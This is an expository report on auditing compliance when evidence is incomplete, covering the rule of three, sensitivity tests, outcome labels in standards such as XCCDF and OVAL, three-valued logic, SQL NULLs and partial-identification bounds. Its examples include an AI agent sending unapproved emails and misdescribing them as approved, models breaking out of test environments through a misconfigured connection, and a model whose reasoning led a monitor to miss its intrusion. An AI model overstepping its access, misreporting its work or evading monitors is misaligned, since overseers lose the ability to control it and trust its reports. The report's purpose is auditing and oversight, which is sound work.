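If an auditor checks a random sample and finds no breaches, a short calculation gives the highest rate of breaches that is still plausible. Let p be the share of all emails that are in breach and n the number checked. When the sample is small compared with the total, the chance that it contains no breaches is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

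p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no breaches in 1,000 emails, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the agent sent 100,000 emails, there could be about 300 breaches. The bound means that if the rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no breaches. It does not mean that there probably are 300 breaches, or that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

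The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. The share of true cases that a search finds is its *sensitivity*, s. If the search finds only some of the breaches, the rate of detected breaches is p × s, and the bound applies to that product. The bound on the true rate is then

p ≈ 3/(ns)

| Emails checked (n) | Sensitivity (s) | Upper bound on the breach rate | Possible breaches among 100,000 emails |
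|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 300 |

A search that finds half of the breaches therefore needs twice as many emails to support the same claim. Sensitivity can also be lower than it looks, because the fractions found at successive stages multiply. If a collection contains 90% of the relevant transcripts, a filter passes 80% of the true cases it receives, and a reader recognises 70% of those, the search finds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the true cases.

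For the 30 red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic's staff read, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the group's small size, shows that up to 34 of its 378 transcripts could have been misuse. The group deserved attention because Anthropic acknowledges, in a footnote reported by The Next Web, that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person for red-teaming. The 30 transcripts rule out widespread misuse in the group, assuming that staff would have recognised it.

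Random samples are much less useful for very rare events. If Anthropic had drawn 3,000 transcripts at random from the 472 million that its filter rejected and found no intrusions, the upper bound would be 0.1%, which still allows about 472,000 intrusions. To rule out more than ten intrusions with the same confidence, reviewers would have to read about 112 million transcripts, nearly a quarter of those rejected. For such events, an auditor learns more by testing whether the search can find known cases.

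### Testing a search with known positives

An auditor can estimate sensitivity by running the search on known positives and counting how many it finds. If there are k of them and the search finds all k, the 95% lower bound on s is the value at which that success would have had a 5% chance:

sᵏ = 0.05

For Anthropic's wider scan, which found all four known incidents, k is 4 and the bound is the fourth root of 0.05, or 47%. A search that misses half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this result does not rule out a miss rate that high.

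| Known positives, all found | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

With a sensitivity of 47%, a clean random sample of 1,000 items gives an upper bound of about 0.63% on the breach rate. This is slightly too confident, because the sensitivity estimate and the sample could both be misleading. Using a 97.5% bound for each keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more and raises the upper bound on the breach rate to about 0.93%.

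Because Anthropic's scan searched a whole collection instead of a random sample, the useful calculation is the chance that it missed every unknown incident. Dividing three by 481 million would give a tiny and meaningless number. If there are m unknown incidents and the scan finds each one independently with probability s, the chance of missing them all is (1 − s)ᵐ. If s is 47%, the scan would miss all of four unknown incidents about 8% of the time, and all of five about 4% of the time. Finding nothing new is therefore compatible with up to four further incidents as severe as the known ones, though it is no evidence that any exist.

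These figures assume that the unknown cases would be as easy to find as the known ones. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same partner, and all involved a misconfigured internet connection. An intrusion from a training environment could look quite different. If the scan found every run, counting runs instead of incidents would raise k to seven and the bound to 65%. But four of the seven were runs of one evaluation that attacked the same company, so they are closer to one test repeated four times.

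Known cases also tend to be easier to find, because somebody has already found them. If an earlier search could detect only obvious intrusions, a later search that finds all of those may also miss the less obvious ones.

Anthropic knew about the four incidents before it ran the wider scan. If its engineers had adjusted the filter until it flagged them, a score of four out of four would have been guaranteed and would not measure the filter's sensitivity. A fair test needs cases that the people who built the search haven't seen. thezvi makes a similar argument about Anthropic's list of ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Having an answer to each listed danger is good evidence of general safety only if nobody had those dangers in mind when designing the defences.

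Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, on the known incidents. The monitors would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. An auditor who tested such a monitor only with agents that admitted what they were doing would have overestimated its sensitivity. For an email audit, the planted cases should therefore include an unapproved email that the agent describes as approved.

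The auditor should add planted cases before anyone assembles the collection, so that they pass through every stage. If they go straight to the final reader, the test measures only that reader. The auditor should count a case as found only if it appears in the final list of breaches, because a case flagged at an earlier stage can still be dismissed. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it uses to train its models, it found that automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed ones, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

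## Labels for each outcome and rules for combining them

The result of a check often passes through several programs and people before it reaches a report. If a program writes "unknown" for a log it couldn't open, and the next person reads this as "not yet tested", that person may spend a day repeating checks that can't succeed. Auditors can borrow labels for test results from several published standards, mostly in computer security and software testing.

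### Labels in existing standards

XCCDF is a US government format for security checklists, such as the settings that every laptop in an agency should have. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) defines nine labels for the result of testing one rule. XCCDF leaves the testing to other software, often a program that uses OVAL, a language for describing the state of a computer. *Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language* (OVAL Community, 2026) has its own six labels.

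W3C's *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema* has five outcome labels, mainly for exchanging results between tools that test whether people with disabilities can use a website. SARIF, a format published by the standards body OASIS, lets developers combine results from static analysis tools, which look for faults in program code without running it. TTCN-3 is a language for writing tests, chiefly of telecommunications equipment.

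| Standard | Nearest to "unverifiable" | Nearest to "never checked" | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCCDF | "error": the engine "could not complete the evaluation"; "unknown": the tool "encountered some problem" | "notchecked": "not evaluated by the checking engine"; "notselected": "not selected in the benchmark" | Yes |
| OVAL | "error": "an error either collecting information or in performing analysis" | "not evaluated": "a choice was made not to evaluate"; "unknown": "no attempt was made to collect information" | Partly, because "unknown" also covers incomplete collection |
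| EARL | "cantTell": "it is unclear if the subject passed or failed the test" | "untested": "the test has not been carried out" | Yes |
| SARIF | "open": the tool ran the rule but had too little information to decide | No label | No |
| TTCN-3 | "inconc", short for inconclusive: neither a pass nor a fail | "none": the test has not set a verdict | Yes |
| Agent-audit papers | "Undecidable" (Zhao), ⊥ (Nian and colleagues) | The same verdict | No |

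EARL is the simplest to adopt because it has one label for each kind of unknown. W3C published it as a note rather than a full standard because too few programs used it, but that doesn't affect the definitions.

XCCDF and OVAL use "unknown" to mean different things. In XCCDF it means that something went wrong, for example that the tool couldn't interpret the testing software's output. In OVAL it usually means that nobody collected the information. A program that copied the word from OVAL to XCCDF would report a check that nobody had attempted as one that had gone wrong.

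In SARIF, a rule that the tool never ran may leave no result, so a reader needs a separate list of the rules that ran. If the tool records a result but leaves out its label, the cautious default is to count that result as a failure.

The agent-audit papers use a single verdict because they address only what can be determined from a given set of records. They don't cover logs that nobody has opened. An auditor who uses "undecidable" in a report should therefore also state whether anyone examined the records.

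OVAL has a second set of labels, which helps auditors because it describes the search for evidence separately from the verdict. Suppose a rule bans a certain remote-access program from a laptop. One tool collects facts about the laptop and labels how the collection went, and another applies the rule.

| Flag on the collected information | Result of "this program must not exist" |
|---|---|
| "does not exist" | True |
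| "not collected" | Unknown |
| "incomplete", nothing found so far | Unknown |
| "incomplete", one copy found | False |
| "error" | Error |

In each of the first three rows, the search did not find the program, but only the first row supports the claim that the laptop doesn't have it. The fourth shows that a partial search can refute the claim. These flags are optional, however. Without them, OVAL's rules check for existence only among the items in the file, so a program that nobody looked for could appear to be absent.

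A result of "true" in OVAL means that the computer matches the description. Many descriptions are of security flaws, so "true" isn't necessarily a pass.

### A procedure for choosing a label

The questions below lead to the six outcomes from the start of the report. Each outcome comes with a list of evidence to attach, so that someone else can check the label.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
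| 1. Does the rule apply to the item? | Go to 2 | *Not applicable*. Attach the record that puts the item outside the rule |
| 2. Did anyone examine the item? | Go to 3 | *Never checked*. Attach the scope, sample, filter or fault that left it out, and the date when the source expires |
| 3. Could the examiner reach and read the source? | Go to 4 | *Unverifiable*. Attach the attempt, the reason it failed and the other sources tried |
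| 4. Did the search find a record? | Go to 6 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Was the source complete for every place where the record could be? | *Checked and absent*. Attach the search and the evidence of completeness | *Unverifiable*. Attach the search and a description of the gap |
| 6. Does the record meet the rule? | *Found and in order*. Attach the record | *Found and out of order*. Attach the record and the condition it breaks |

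Completeness comes after the search because it matters only when no suitable record turns up.

If nobody knows whether the rule applies, the reviewer should go on to question 2. The item counts as never-checked if nobody has looked into it, and as unverifiable if somebody has and still can't tell. It is also unverifiable if the record lacks the field needed for question 6, unless another source has that field.

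When more than one record could satisfy the rule, a "no" at question 6 doesn't always prove a breach, because the reviewer may have found a faulty approval while a valid one may have been lost. The reviewer should return to question 5 and use "found and out of order" only if the source is complete.

Suppose an insurer uses software to assess claims and requires a claims handler to review every refusal before the letter goes out. An auditor considers four claims.

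The software paid Claim 1 in full. The rule covers only refusals, so the auditor marks the item "not applicable" and attaches the payment record.

Claim 2 was for £400, and the software refused it. The auditor searched only refusals above £1,000 and therefore labels this one "never checked", recording the threshold with the label. Someone could still check the claim in a few minutes, but the auditor notes that the insurer will delete the review log in March.

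The software refused claim 3, and a search of the review log found no review. The log has an unbroken series of heartbeats from the day the claim arrived until the letter was sent, and the number of entries matches the running total kept by the review tool. The review is therefore labeled "checked and absent". The insurer broke the rule because the rule requires a review.

**Claim 4.** The log contains a review dated the day after the letter, which is too late, so the answer to question 6 is no. But the log is missing three hours of entries from the day before the letter went out, and these could have included an earlier review, so the item is unverifiable. The auditor should attach the late review as well as the gap, since a handler who had already reviewed the claim would have had little reason to review it again.

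Labels can change when new evidence arrives. XCCDF requires an auditor who overrides a result to record the old label, the new label, the reason, the time and the name of the person who authorised the change. In the specification's example, "Bob Smith" changes a failure to a pass 25 minutes after the test because the computer's settings were stricter than the check was designed to recognise. Adding an override to signed results breaks the signature, so nobody can make the change unnoticed.

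### Combining labels

A manager usually wants one result for a whole rule or system. *Three-valued logic* adds a third value, "unknown", to true and false, and gives a way to combine results without guessing the unknown ones.

Before combining the six outcomes, the auditor has to reduce them to three values: pass, fail and unknown. Records in order are passes, records out of order are failures, and "checked and absent" can be either, depending on the rule. Unverifiable and never-checked items are unknown. The auditor leaves out items the rule doesn't cover, and if no items remain, the result for the rule is "not applicable".

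Let a failure be 0, an unknown ½ and a pass 1. Then

- a AND b = min(a, b)
- a OR b = max(a, b)
- NOT a = 1 − a

AND applies when every item has to pass. One failure makes the minimum 0, so the whole fails. The whole passes only if every item does, and any other combination is unknown. OR applies when one passing item is enough. For example, if either of two directors may approve a payment, one valid approval is sufficient, whatever the state of the other director's records.

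These formulas come from replacing each unknown with a pass and then with a failure, and comparing the results. "Fail AND unknown" is a failure either way. "Pass AND unknown" could be a pass or a failure, so the result is unknown.

The report should still give the number of each kind of unknown beside the combined result, because what further work can achieve depends on these numbers. Suppose a rule covers 50 refusals, of which 29 passed, one is unverifiable and 20 were never checked. Checking the 20 could uncover a breach, which would settle the combined result. If all 20 passed, the result would still be unknown because of the unverifiable refusal. A manager who wants to show that the insurer followed the rule should therefore first find out whether there is another source of evidence for that refusal.

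Three-valued logic can be more cautious than necessary because it treats every unknown separately. Suppose director A must approve payments inside the EU and director B all others. Both approved a payment, but nobody knows where the recipient is. The rule is

(inside the EU AND A approved) OR (outside the EU AND B approved)

The calculation gives max(min(½, 1), min(½, 1)) = ½, which means "unknown". But the recipient is either inside or outside the EU, and the payment complies in both cases. An auditor who gets "unknown" from a program can sometimes resolve it by checking each possibility in this way. The error is at least a safe one, since the calculation never turns an unknown into a pass.

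XCCDF's combination tables are less safe. Waltermire and colleagues write that a check made of several parts joined by AND passes only if all the parts pass. But under the table that software must use, the check can pass even if some parts were never checked.

| Combination | Three-valued logic | XCCDF |
|---|---|---|
| Pass AND "unknown" | Unknown | "unknown" |
| Pass AND "notchecked" | Unknown | "pass" |
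| "notapplicable" AND "notchecked" | Unknown | "notapplicable" |
| Fail OR "notchecked" | Unknown | "fail" |

In the second row, a rule with two conditions passes although only one was tested. In the third, the combined label doesn't show that anything still needs checking. The error in the last row counts against the audited party, because the unchecked alternative might have satisfied the rule.

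The specification doesn't explain this choice. One likely reason is that many checklists include rules that no program can test, and with a stricter table, a single such rule could prevent a combined check from ever passing. TTCN-3 works similarly. When it combines the verdicts of several test components, a "none" doesn't change a "pass", so a component that stopped before testing anything would leave the overall verdict at "pass" if the others had passed.

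### Checking a policy while the log is still growing

Some of the facts needed for a verdict may arrive after the audit begins. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a program for such audits and applies it to HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' health information. The program treats a log as a function that assigns true, false or unknown to every basic statement, such as "the hospital sent this message to this doctor at this time".

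They describe four ways in which a log can be incomplete:

- *Subjective*: the policy depends on a human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
- *Future*: the policy depends on something that hasn't happened yet.
- *Spatial*: another site holds the information.
- *Past*: the log may omit moments that did occur.

Subjective and spatial gaps often just mean that nobody has asked the right person or opened the other site's log. A past gap is more likely to leave an item unverifiable. Future gaps don't fit any of the six outcomes well, because nobody can have broken a deadline that hasn't passed. The simplest treatment is to carry the item over to the next audit with its deadline.

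The program takes a log L and a policy φ, settles everything that the log can settle, and returns a *residual policy* ψ containing the rest:

reduce(L, φ) = ψ

When the log grows to L′, the auditor runs the program again on L′ and ψ. Statements that were true or false in L must keep those values in L′, while unknown ones may become either. Garg and colleagues prove that each run finishes, that any later log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one, and that the residual policy contains no statements from the log except unknown ones.

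In their worked example, the policy is that when patients ask for their own information, someone in the records department must reply as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The first log covers days 1, 3 and 7 and contains one request, which Alice made on day 3 for her medical record. The program can't determine whether anyone complied, so it returns two duties: someone must answer Alice by day 33, and the policy still applies to any other request that may appear.

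By the second run, the log also shows that Bob, who works in records, sent Alice a message on day 11. The program can confirm the date and Bob's role, but it can't judge the content of a message or what was feasible. It leaves three questions for a person:

1. Does the message contain Alice's medical record?
2. Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
3. Was it infeasible to reply on day 7?

If the message turns out to be only an acknowledgement, the residual policy still allows for a proper reply by day 33. It also requires checking any other moment between days 3 and 11 that a later log reveals. Instead of a bare "unknown", the auditor has a list of open questions and can assign each one to someone.

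The duty to check other requests remains as long as new requests could enter the log. A claim about all requests therefore stays open even after the auditor has resolved every request on record, unless the log is known to be complete.

HIPAA has 84 clauses about sending health information. Garg and colleagues estimate that the program could settle every basic statement in 17 of them automatically, and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24. The remaining 43 depend more on human judgement. These estimates are based on the wording of the law, so they hold only if a hospital's log contains the necessary facts.

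The method also assumes that logs only gain information. But an auditor may learn that a source was faulty, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot logs, and have to change "false" back to "unknown". The residual policy can't reflect this change because the program has already removed the duties it settled using the faulty source. The auditor should keep the original policy and each version of the log, and start again from the original policy when a source proves unreliable.

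### Conditional compliance

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that tries to complete a log with missing entries by adding events that would make it follow the required procedure. Reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would explain it is called *abduction*.

The example is a simplified procedure for getting a permit to stay in Italy. Visitors from the EU who stay for more than 30 days must arrive, get an identity certificate, present it and then receive the permit. Those who stay for 30 days or less only have to declare their presence. Visitors from elsewhere have to fill in documents and have them checked before presenting them. The program sorts logs into three groups.

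| Result | What the log contains | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Strong compliance* | Every step of one permitted route, in order | No assumptions needed |
| *Conditional compliance* | Arrival, an undated identity certificate and the permit | The log fits if the visitor got the certificate after arriving and presented it before receiving the permit |
| *Non-compliance* | An identity certificate and a check of documents | These steps belong to different routes, so no additional events can make the log fit |

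Whether a conditionally compliant case actually complied is still unknown. In the second row, the visitor may have presented the certificate, or an official may have issued the permit without seeing it. Chesani and colleagues check only whether some compliant history fits the log, which may also fit a non-compliant one. A report that shortened "conditionally compliant" to "compliant" would record an unknown outcome as a pass.

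The assumptions are the useful part of the result because the auditor learns from them what to look for, in this case a record of the visitor presenting the certificate. Several sets of assumptions may complete the log, and the auditor needs to find evidence for only one.

An analyst limits what the program can assume by marking each step of the procedure as always, never or possibly observable in the log. If an always-observable step has no entry, the program can't assume one, and that route fails. This mark serves the same purpose as a completeness statement. If a step is never observable, such as a conversation at a counter, the program has to assume that it happened.

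Steps without a mark count as possibly observable, which makes the test very lenient. If no step were always observable, an empty log would be conditionally compliant, since the program could assume that a whole permitted route had been followed. An operator could also improve its results by marking a step "never observable" when the system does log it. An auditor should check these marks, for example by carrying out the step once and looking for the entry.

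### How software turns unknowns into passes

Even if every item is labelled correctly, a program that summarises the results can lose the unknowns. This is common in databases. SQL, the standard query language, stores a missing value as NULL and uses three-valued logic (true, false and unknown).

| Email | approved |
|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE |
| 2 | TRUE |
| 3 | TRUE |
| 4 | FALSE |
| 5 | NULL |

An analyst looks for breaches with this query:

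`SELECT * FROM emails WHERE approved = FALSE`

For email 5, the database compares NULL with FALSE, and the result is unknown. A WHERE clause returns only rows where the condition is true, so the query returns just email 4. The analyst subtracts one breach from five emails and reports four passes, or 80%. The query is correct. The error is in the subtraction, which is valid only if every email either passed or failed.

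Other ordinary queries give different figures. SQL's averaging function skips NULLs, so with TRUE converted to 1 and FALSE to 0, it returns three out of four, or 75%. Dividing the three recorded approvals by all five emails gives 60%. Counting passes and breaches with separate queries exposes the problem, because the counts are three and one, which total four instead of five.

SQL can also handle the same unknown in opposite ways. A CHECK constraint is a condition that the database applies before accepting a row, such as "the approval time is earlier than the sending time". The database rejects a row only if the condition is false. If a row has no approval time, the condition is unknown, so the database accepts the row. An engineer who relied on this constraint to guarantee approvals would also have to forbid NULL in the approval time column.

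Some unknowns don't appear in the result at all, even as a NULL. If emails and approvals are in separate tables, an inner join, the usual way to combine them, returns only emails that have an approval entry. It drops the emails without one, which the auditor most needs to see, but a left join from the emails table keeps them.

NULL can't show whether a check failed or never took place. It is safer to store one of the six outcomes as text, forbid NULL and make "never checked" the default, so that every row starts with the correct label. The summary can count the rows under each label, and the counts should add up to the total number of items.

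Live monitoring has the same problem. Amazon CloudWatch collects measurements from computer systems and raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit. Suppose a script counts unapproved emails every five minutes and sends the number to CloudWatch, with an alarm set for anything above zero. If the script crashes, the numbers stop arriving, and the alarm's status then depends on how its owner set it to treat missing data.

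| Setting for missing data | Alarm after the script crashes |
|---|---|
| "missing" (the default) | Insufficient data |
| "notBreaching" | OK |
| "breaching" | In alarm |
| "ignore" | Stays as it was, which was probably OK |

With "notBreaching", the screen stays green for as long as the script is broken. The setting is appropriate for measurements that a system sends only when an error occurs, because missing data then normally means that there were no errors. It could also mean that the system has stopped, so the system needs a second alarm on a signal that should always arrive, such as a heartbeat, with missing data set to "breaching".

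XCCDF scoring leaves some unknowns out of the calculation and counts others as failures. In the default method, each rule's score is the number of passes divided by the number of results that count, times 100. Results labelled "notapplicable", "notchecked", "notselected" or "informational" don't count. Results labelled "error" or "unknown" count as failures. A "fixed" result, for a fault that someone has since repaired, counts as a pass.

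Suppose a checklist has ten rules of equal weight. Six pass, one fails, and the other three need administrator rights that the scanning program doesn't have. The program labels those three "error", which keeps them in the total, so the score is 6/10, or 60. The operator then switches to a program that doesn't support the three checks and labels them "notchecked", which removes them from the total. The score rises to 6/7, or about 86, although the computer is the same and nobody has learned anything new about it. An operator can therefore get a higher score by skipping a difficult check than by attempting it and getting an error.

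A separate method, the *flat* model, gives the points earned and the maximum available, here 6 and 7. A reader who knows the checklist has ten rules can see that three are missing, which the default score of 86 doesn't show.

The *absolute* model is supposed to be the strictest, giving a score of 1 only if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise. Its formula gives 1 if the points earned equal the maximum available. Unchecked rules don't count toward that maximum, so a computer that passed one rule and had nine unchecked would earn one point out of one and score 1. If no rule had been checked, both numbers would be zero, and the formula, taken literally, would again give 1.

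A reader who has the full results file can avoid these problems by recounting the labels, since the file must contain a result for every rule that the checklist selected. Rules that the operator deselected may be missing, so the reader also needs the original checklist. OVAL files need a similar check because the operator can set them to leave out any category of result, including "unknown" and "not evaluated", but every file must list the categories it includes.

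## How to report rates when some outcomes are unknown

Suppose a firm's AI agent sent 1,000 external emails in March, under a rule that a person must approve each one first. An auditor looks for the approvals and gets these results:

| Outcome | Emails |
|---|---|
| Found and in order | 900 |
| Checked and absent | 12 |
| Unverifiable | 38 |
| Never checked | 50 |

The firm's managers want to know the *breach rate*, the share of emails that went out without a valid approval. The auditor could report any of four breach rates, depending on how they treat the 88 emails with unknown outcomes.

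| Treatment of the 88 unknown emails | Calculation | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Leave them out | 12 / 912 | 1.3% |
| Count them as failures | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Report both extremes | 12 / 1,000 to 100 / 1,000 | 1.2% to 10% |

An auditor who leaves out the 88 unknown emails is assuming, without evidence, that they contain about one breach. Leaving them out can look like a small, careful correction because 1.2% and 1.3% are so close. Only reporting the range avoids any assumption about these emails.

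### Where the range comes from

Let N be the number of emails that the rule covers, F the number of proven breaches and U the number of unknowns. The true number of breaches can't be lower than F or higher than F + U, so

F/N ≤ breach rate ≤ (F + U)/N

The width of the range is U/N, the share of emails with unknown outcomes. Here it is 8.8 percentage points.

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general version, which he first published in 1989. It splits the rate into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't:

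breach rate = (rate among known emails × share known) + (rate among unknown emails × share unknown)

With x for the rate among the unknown emails, this becomes

breach rate = 1.2% + 8.8% × x

The auditor knows everything in this equation except x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The rate is 1.2% if x is 0 and 10% if x is 1. Without further assumptions, every whole number of breaches from 12 to 100 fits the records, so the midpoint of the range is no more likely than any other value.

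A larger audit doesn't reduce the uncertainty from unknown outcomes if the same share of emails is unknown. If the 1,000 emails were a random sample from a much larger number, chance would add more uncertainty, and a 95% margin would widen the range to about 0.6% to 12%. With a sample of 100,000, that margin would almost vanish, but the range would still run from about 1.2% to 10%. Manski argues that auditors or researchers can reduce the remaining uncertainty only by collecting better data.

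How the auditor counts unknowns can even reverse a trend. Suppose the firm repairs its logging, and in April the auditor finds 20 breaches and 10 unknowns among another 1,000 emails. If unknowns count as passes, the breach rate rises from 1.2% to 2.0%, so the firm appears to be doing worse after improving its records. If they count as failures, the rate falls from 10% to 3.0%. The ranges for the two months overlap, so nobody can tell whether approvals became more or less reliable.

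Some statisticians find such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested in 1954 that survey researchers calculate the largest error that missing answers could cause, but Cochran later decided that the resulting values were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range accurately describes what the data support, and that researchers should accept it instead of adding assumptions they can't defend.

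How useful a range is to an auditor also depends on the decision. If the firm tolerates a breach rate of up to 15%, a range of 1.2% to 10% shows that it met its limit. If it tolerates only 1%, the same range shows that it exceeded its limit. The question stays open only if the limit falls inside the range, for example at 5%, which gives the auditor a reason to do more work.

### What more checking achieves

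Each email that the auditor resolves narrows the range by 0.1 percentage points. An approved email lowers the top of the range, and an unapproved one raises the bottom.

| Further result | Breaches | Unknowns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 88 | 1.2% to 10% |
| All 50 unchecked emails had approvals | 12 | 38 | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| 47 of the 50 had approvals and 3 did not | 15 | 38 | 1.5% to 5.3% |
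| All 50 had approvals, and a backup shows approvals for 30 of the other 38 | 12 | 8 | 1.2% to 2.0% |

The auditor can reach 5.0% just by opening an existing log. Going further requires another source, such as a backup, for the 38 unverifiable emails.

*Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating risk from partly observed outcomes, ranks further data collection by how much uncertainty it removes for the effort required. This is easy to apply to a simple breach rate, since every resolved email narrows the range equally. If checking an email takes a minute and restoring the backup takes an engineer two days, the backup takes about 25 minutes for each of the 38 emails, assuming it resolves them all, so the auditor should check the 50 first.

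### When it is safe to leave unknowns out

Leaving out unknown outcomes is defensible if chance alone determined which emails have unknown outcomes. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*, which Manski defines as missing for reasons independent of the actual outcomes.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 emails had no approval, a true rate of 2%, and the auditor had time to check only 950. If a program picked the 50 to skip at random, the auditor would expect to find about 19 breaches among the 950, which is also 2%.

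In the March example, an auditor who skipped the 50 emails this way could calculate the range from the other 950, which gives 12/950 to 50/950, or 1.3% to 5.3%, give or take a few tenths of a point for chance. But if the auditor worked through the emails by date and ran out of time, the 50 are the last ones of the month, when staff may have been rushing to meet a deadline and skipped approvals more often than usual.

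Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. The one case he identifies where scientists agree on it is an ideal randomised experiment, in which researchers use chance to decide which outcomes they will see. An auditor who selects a sample at random is in a similar position, but a firm that loses some of its records is not.

The assumption is most misleading when the fault under audit also prevents evidence from being recorded. Suppose the approval server crashed one afternoon and couldn't write to its log. The firm had set the agent to send emails anyway if the server didn't respond, and all 38 unverifiable emails went out during the crash without approval. If the 50 unchecked emails contain no breaches, the true breach rate is (12 + 38)/1,000, or 5.0%. Leaving out the 38 gives 12/962, or 1.2%.

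A gap in the records can bias the result even if it is unrelated to the fault. Suppose instead that a storage migration destroyed one afternoon of the approval log. An email can be approved up to a week before it is sent, so the lost afternoon falls within the approval period of 400 emails. In the example below, the true breach rate is 2% both for these emails and for the other 600.

| | Emails that someone could have approved on the lost afternoon | All other emails |
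|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 600 |
| No approval | 8 | 12 |
| Approved, and the record survives | 362 | 588 |
| Approved, but the migration destroyed the record | 30 | 0 |

The auditor finds 362 approvals in the affected group and marks those emails "found and in order". The other 38 are unverifiable, and 8 of them (21%) are breaches. The auditor could clear most of the approved emails but none of the unapproved ones, so all the breaches stayed among the unknowns.

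An auditor who left out only those 38 would report 12/962, or 1.2%, again well below the true 2.0%. The correct method is to leave out all 400 emails in the affected group, including those with surviving approvals, which gives 12/600, or 2.0%. This works because the auditor excludes emails by date, whatever the search found. It still assumes that staff were as careful in the affected period as in the rest of the month.

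Unchecked outcomes cause a similar problem in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that researchers may misjudge a diagnostic test's accuracy if they use only patients whom doctors selected for a definitive examination, which is called *verification bias*. An auditor would risk the same error by checking only the emails a monitor had flagged and then using them to estimate how many breaches the monitor catches.

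### Assumptions between the extremes

An auditor who knows something about the missing records can state it as an assumption and report a narrower range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends showing how much each added assumption narrows the range, so readers can see which part of the result comes from the data.

| Assumption about the unknown emails | Breach rate |
|---|---|
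| None | 1.2% to 10% |
| The auditor skipped the 50 at random | About 1.3% to 5.3% |
| Their breach rate is at most 10 points above that of the known emails | 1.2% to 2.2% |
| Their breach rate is the same as that of the known emails | 1.3% |

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a limit like this 10-point one a *bounded-variation* assumption, because it restricts how far the average of the unseen outcomes can differ from the average of the seen ones. The limit needs support from evidence about the case at hand, such as results from an earlier month when the log was intact.

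A limit that looks generous can still be wrong. If an auditor found that the 50 unchecked emails were sound and then applied the 10-point limit to the remaining 38, they would report a range of 1.2% to 1.6%, which is below the true rate of 2.0% in the example of the lost afternoon. This illustrates Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

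Manski also explains how to combine ranges from several groups. In his example, the data on three doctors' patients give survival rates of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three groups have the same survival rate, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. An auditor could do this for three offices that use the same agent, but only by assuming that the offices have equal breach rates. In many audits, the auditor is looking for differences between offices, among other things.

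### Outcomes that no log can hold

Some audit questions concern events that never happened. Suppose a lender's software approves 700 of 1,000 loan applications and refuses the other 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 fail to repay. The auditor wants to know whether the software refuses people who would have repaid. The auditor can't learn this even from a complete log, because the refused applicants never had a loan to repay.

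If the lender had approved everyone, the share failing to repay could have been anywhere from 3.5% (35 of 1,000) to 33.5% (335 of 1,000). The number of refused applicants who would have repaid could be from 0 to 300.

The right label depends on the question. If a lender's software refused an applicant, "Did the applicant repay the loan?" is not applicable because there was no loan, and "Would the applicant have repaid?" is unverifiable. The auditor can still check whether the software followed the lender's policy, because the refusal happened and the log can contain it.

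Researchers who train predictive models call a recorded outcome a *label*. In bail cases, courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used this example in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which gave this difficulty its name. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying problem that the data come from the same decision system researchers want to improve.

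Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judge released and have a model pick the ten riskiest to detain. They compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. All the outcomes they need are on record, because a judge released everyone in the comparison. The method can't assess a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained, and it depends on the judges seeing similar defendants.

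Estimates of missing outcomes based on people with similar files may be wrong. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a judge may act on information that the file doesn't contain, so a detained defendant may pose a different risk from a released defendant with an identical file. In general, the paper obtains only a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded details.

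Training a new model only on accepted people can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant has a good outcome. The more confident the model becomes, the better it fits those outcomes, so retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting available, and there is no outcome data from rejected applicants to correct it.

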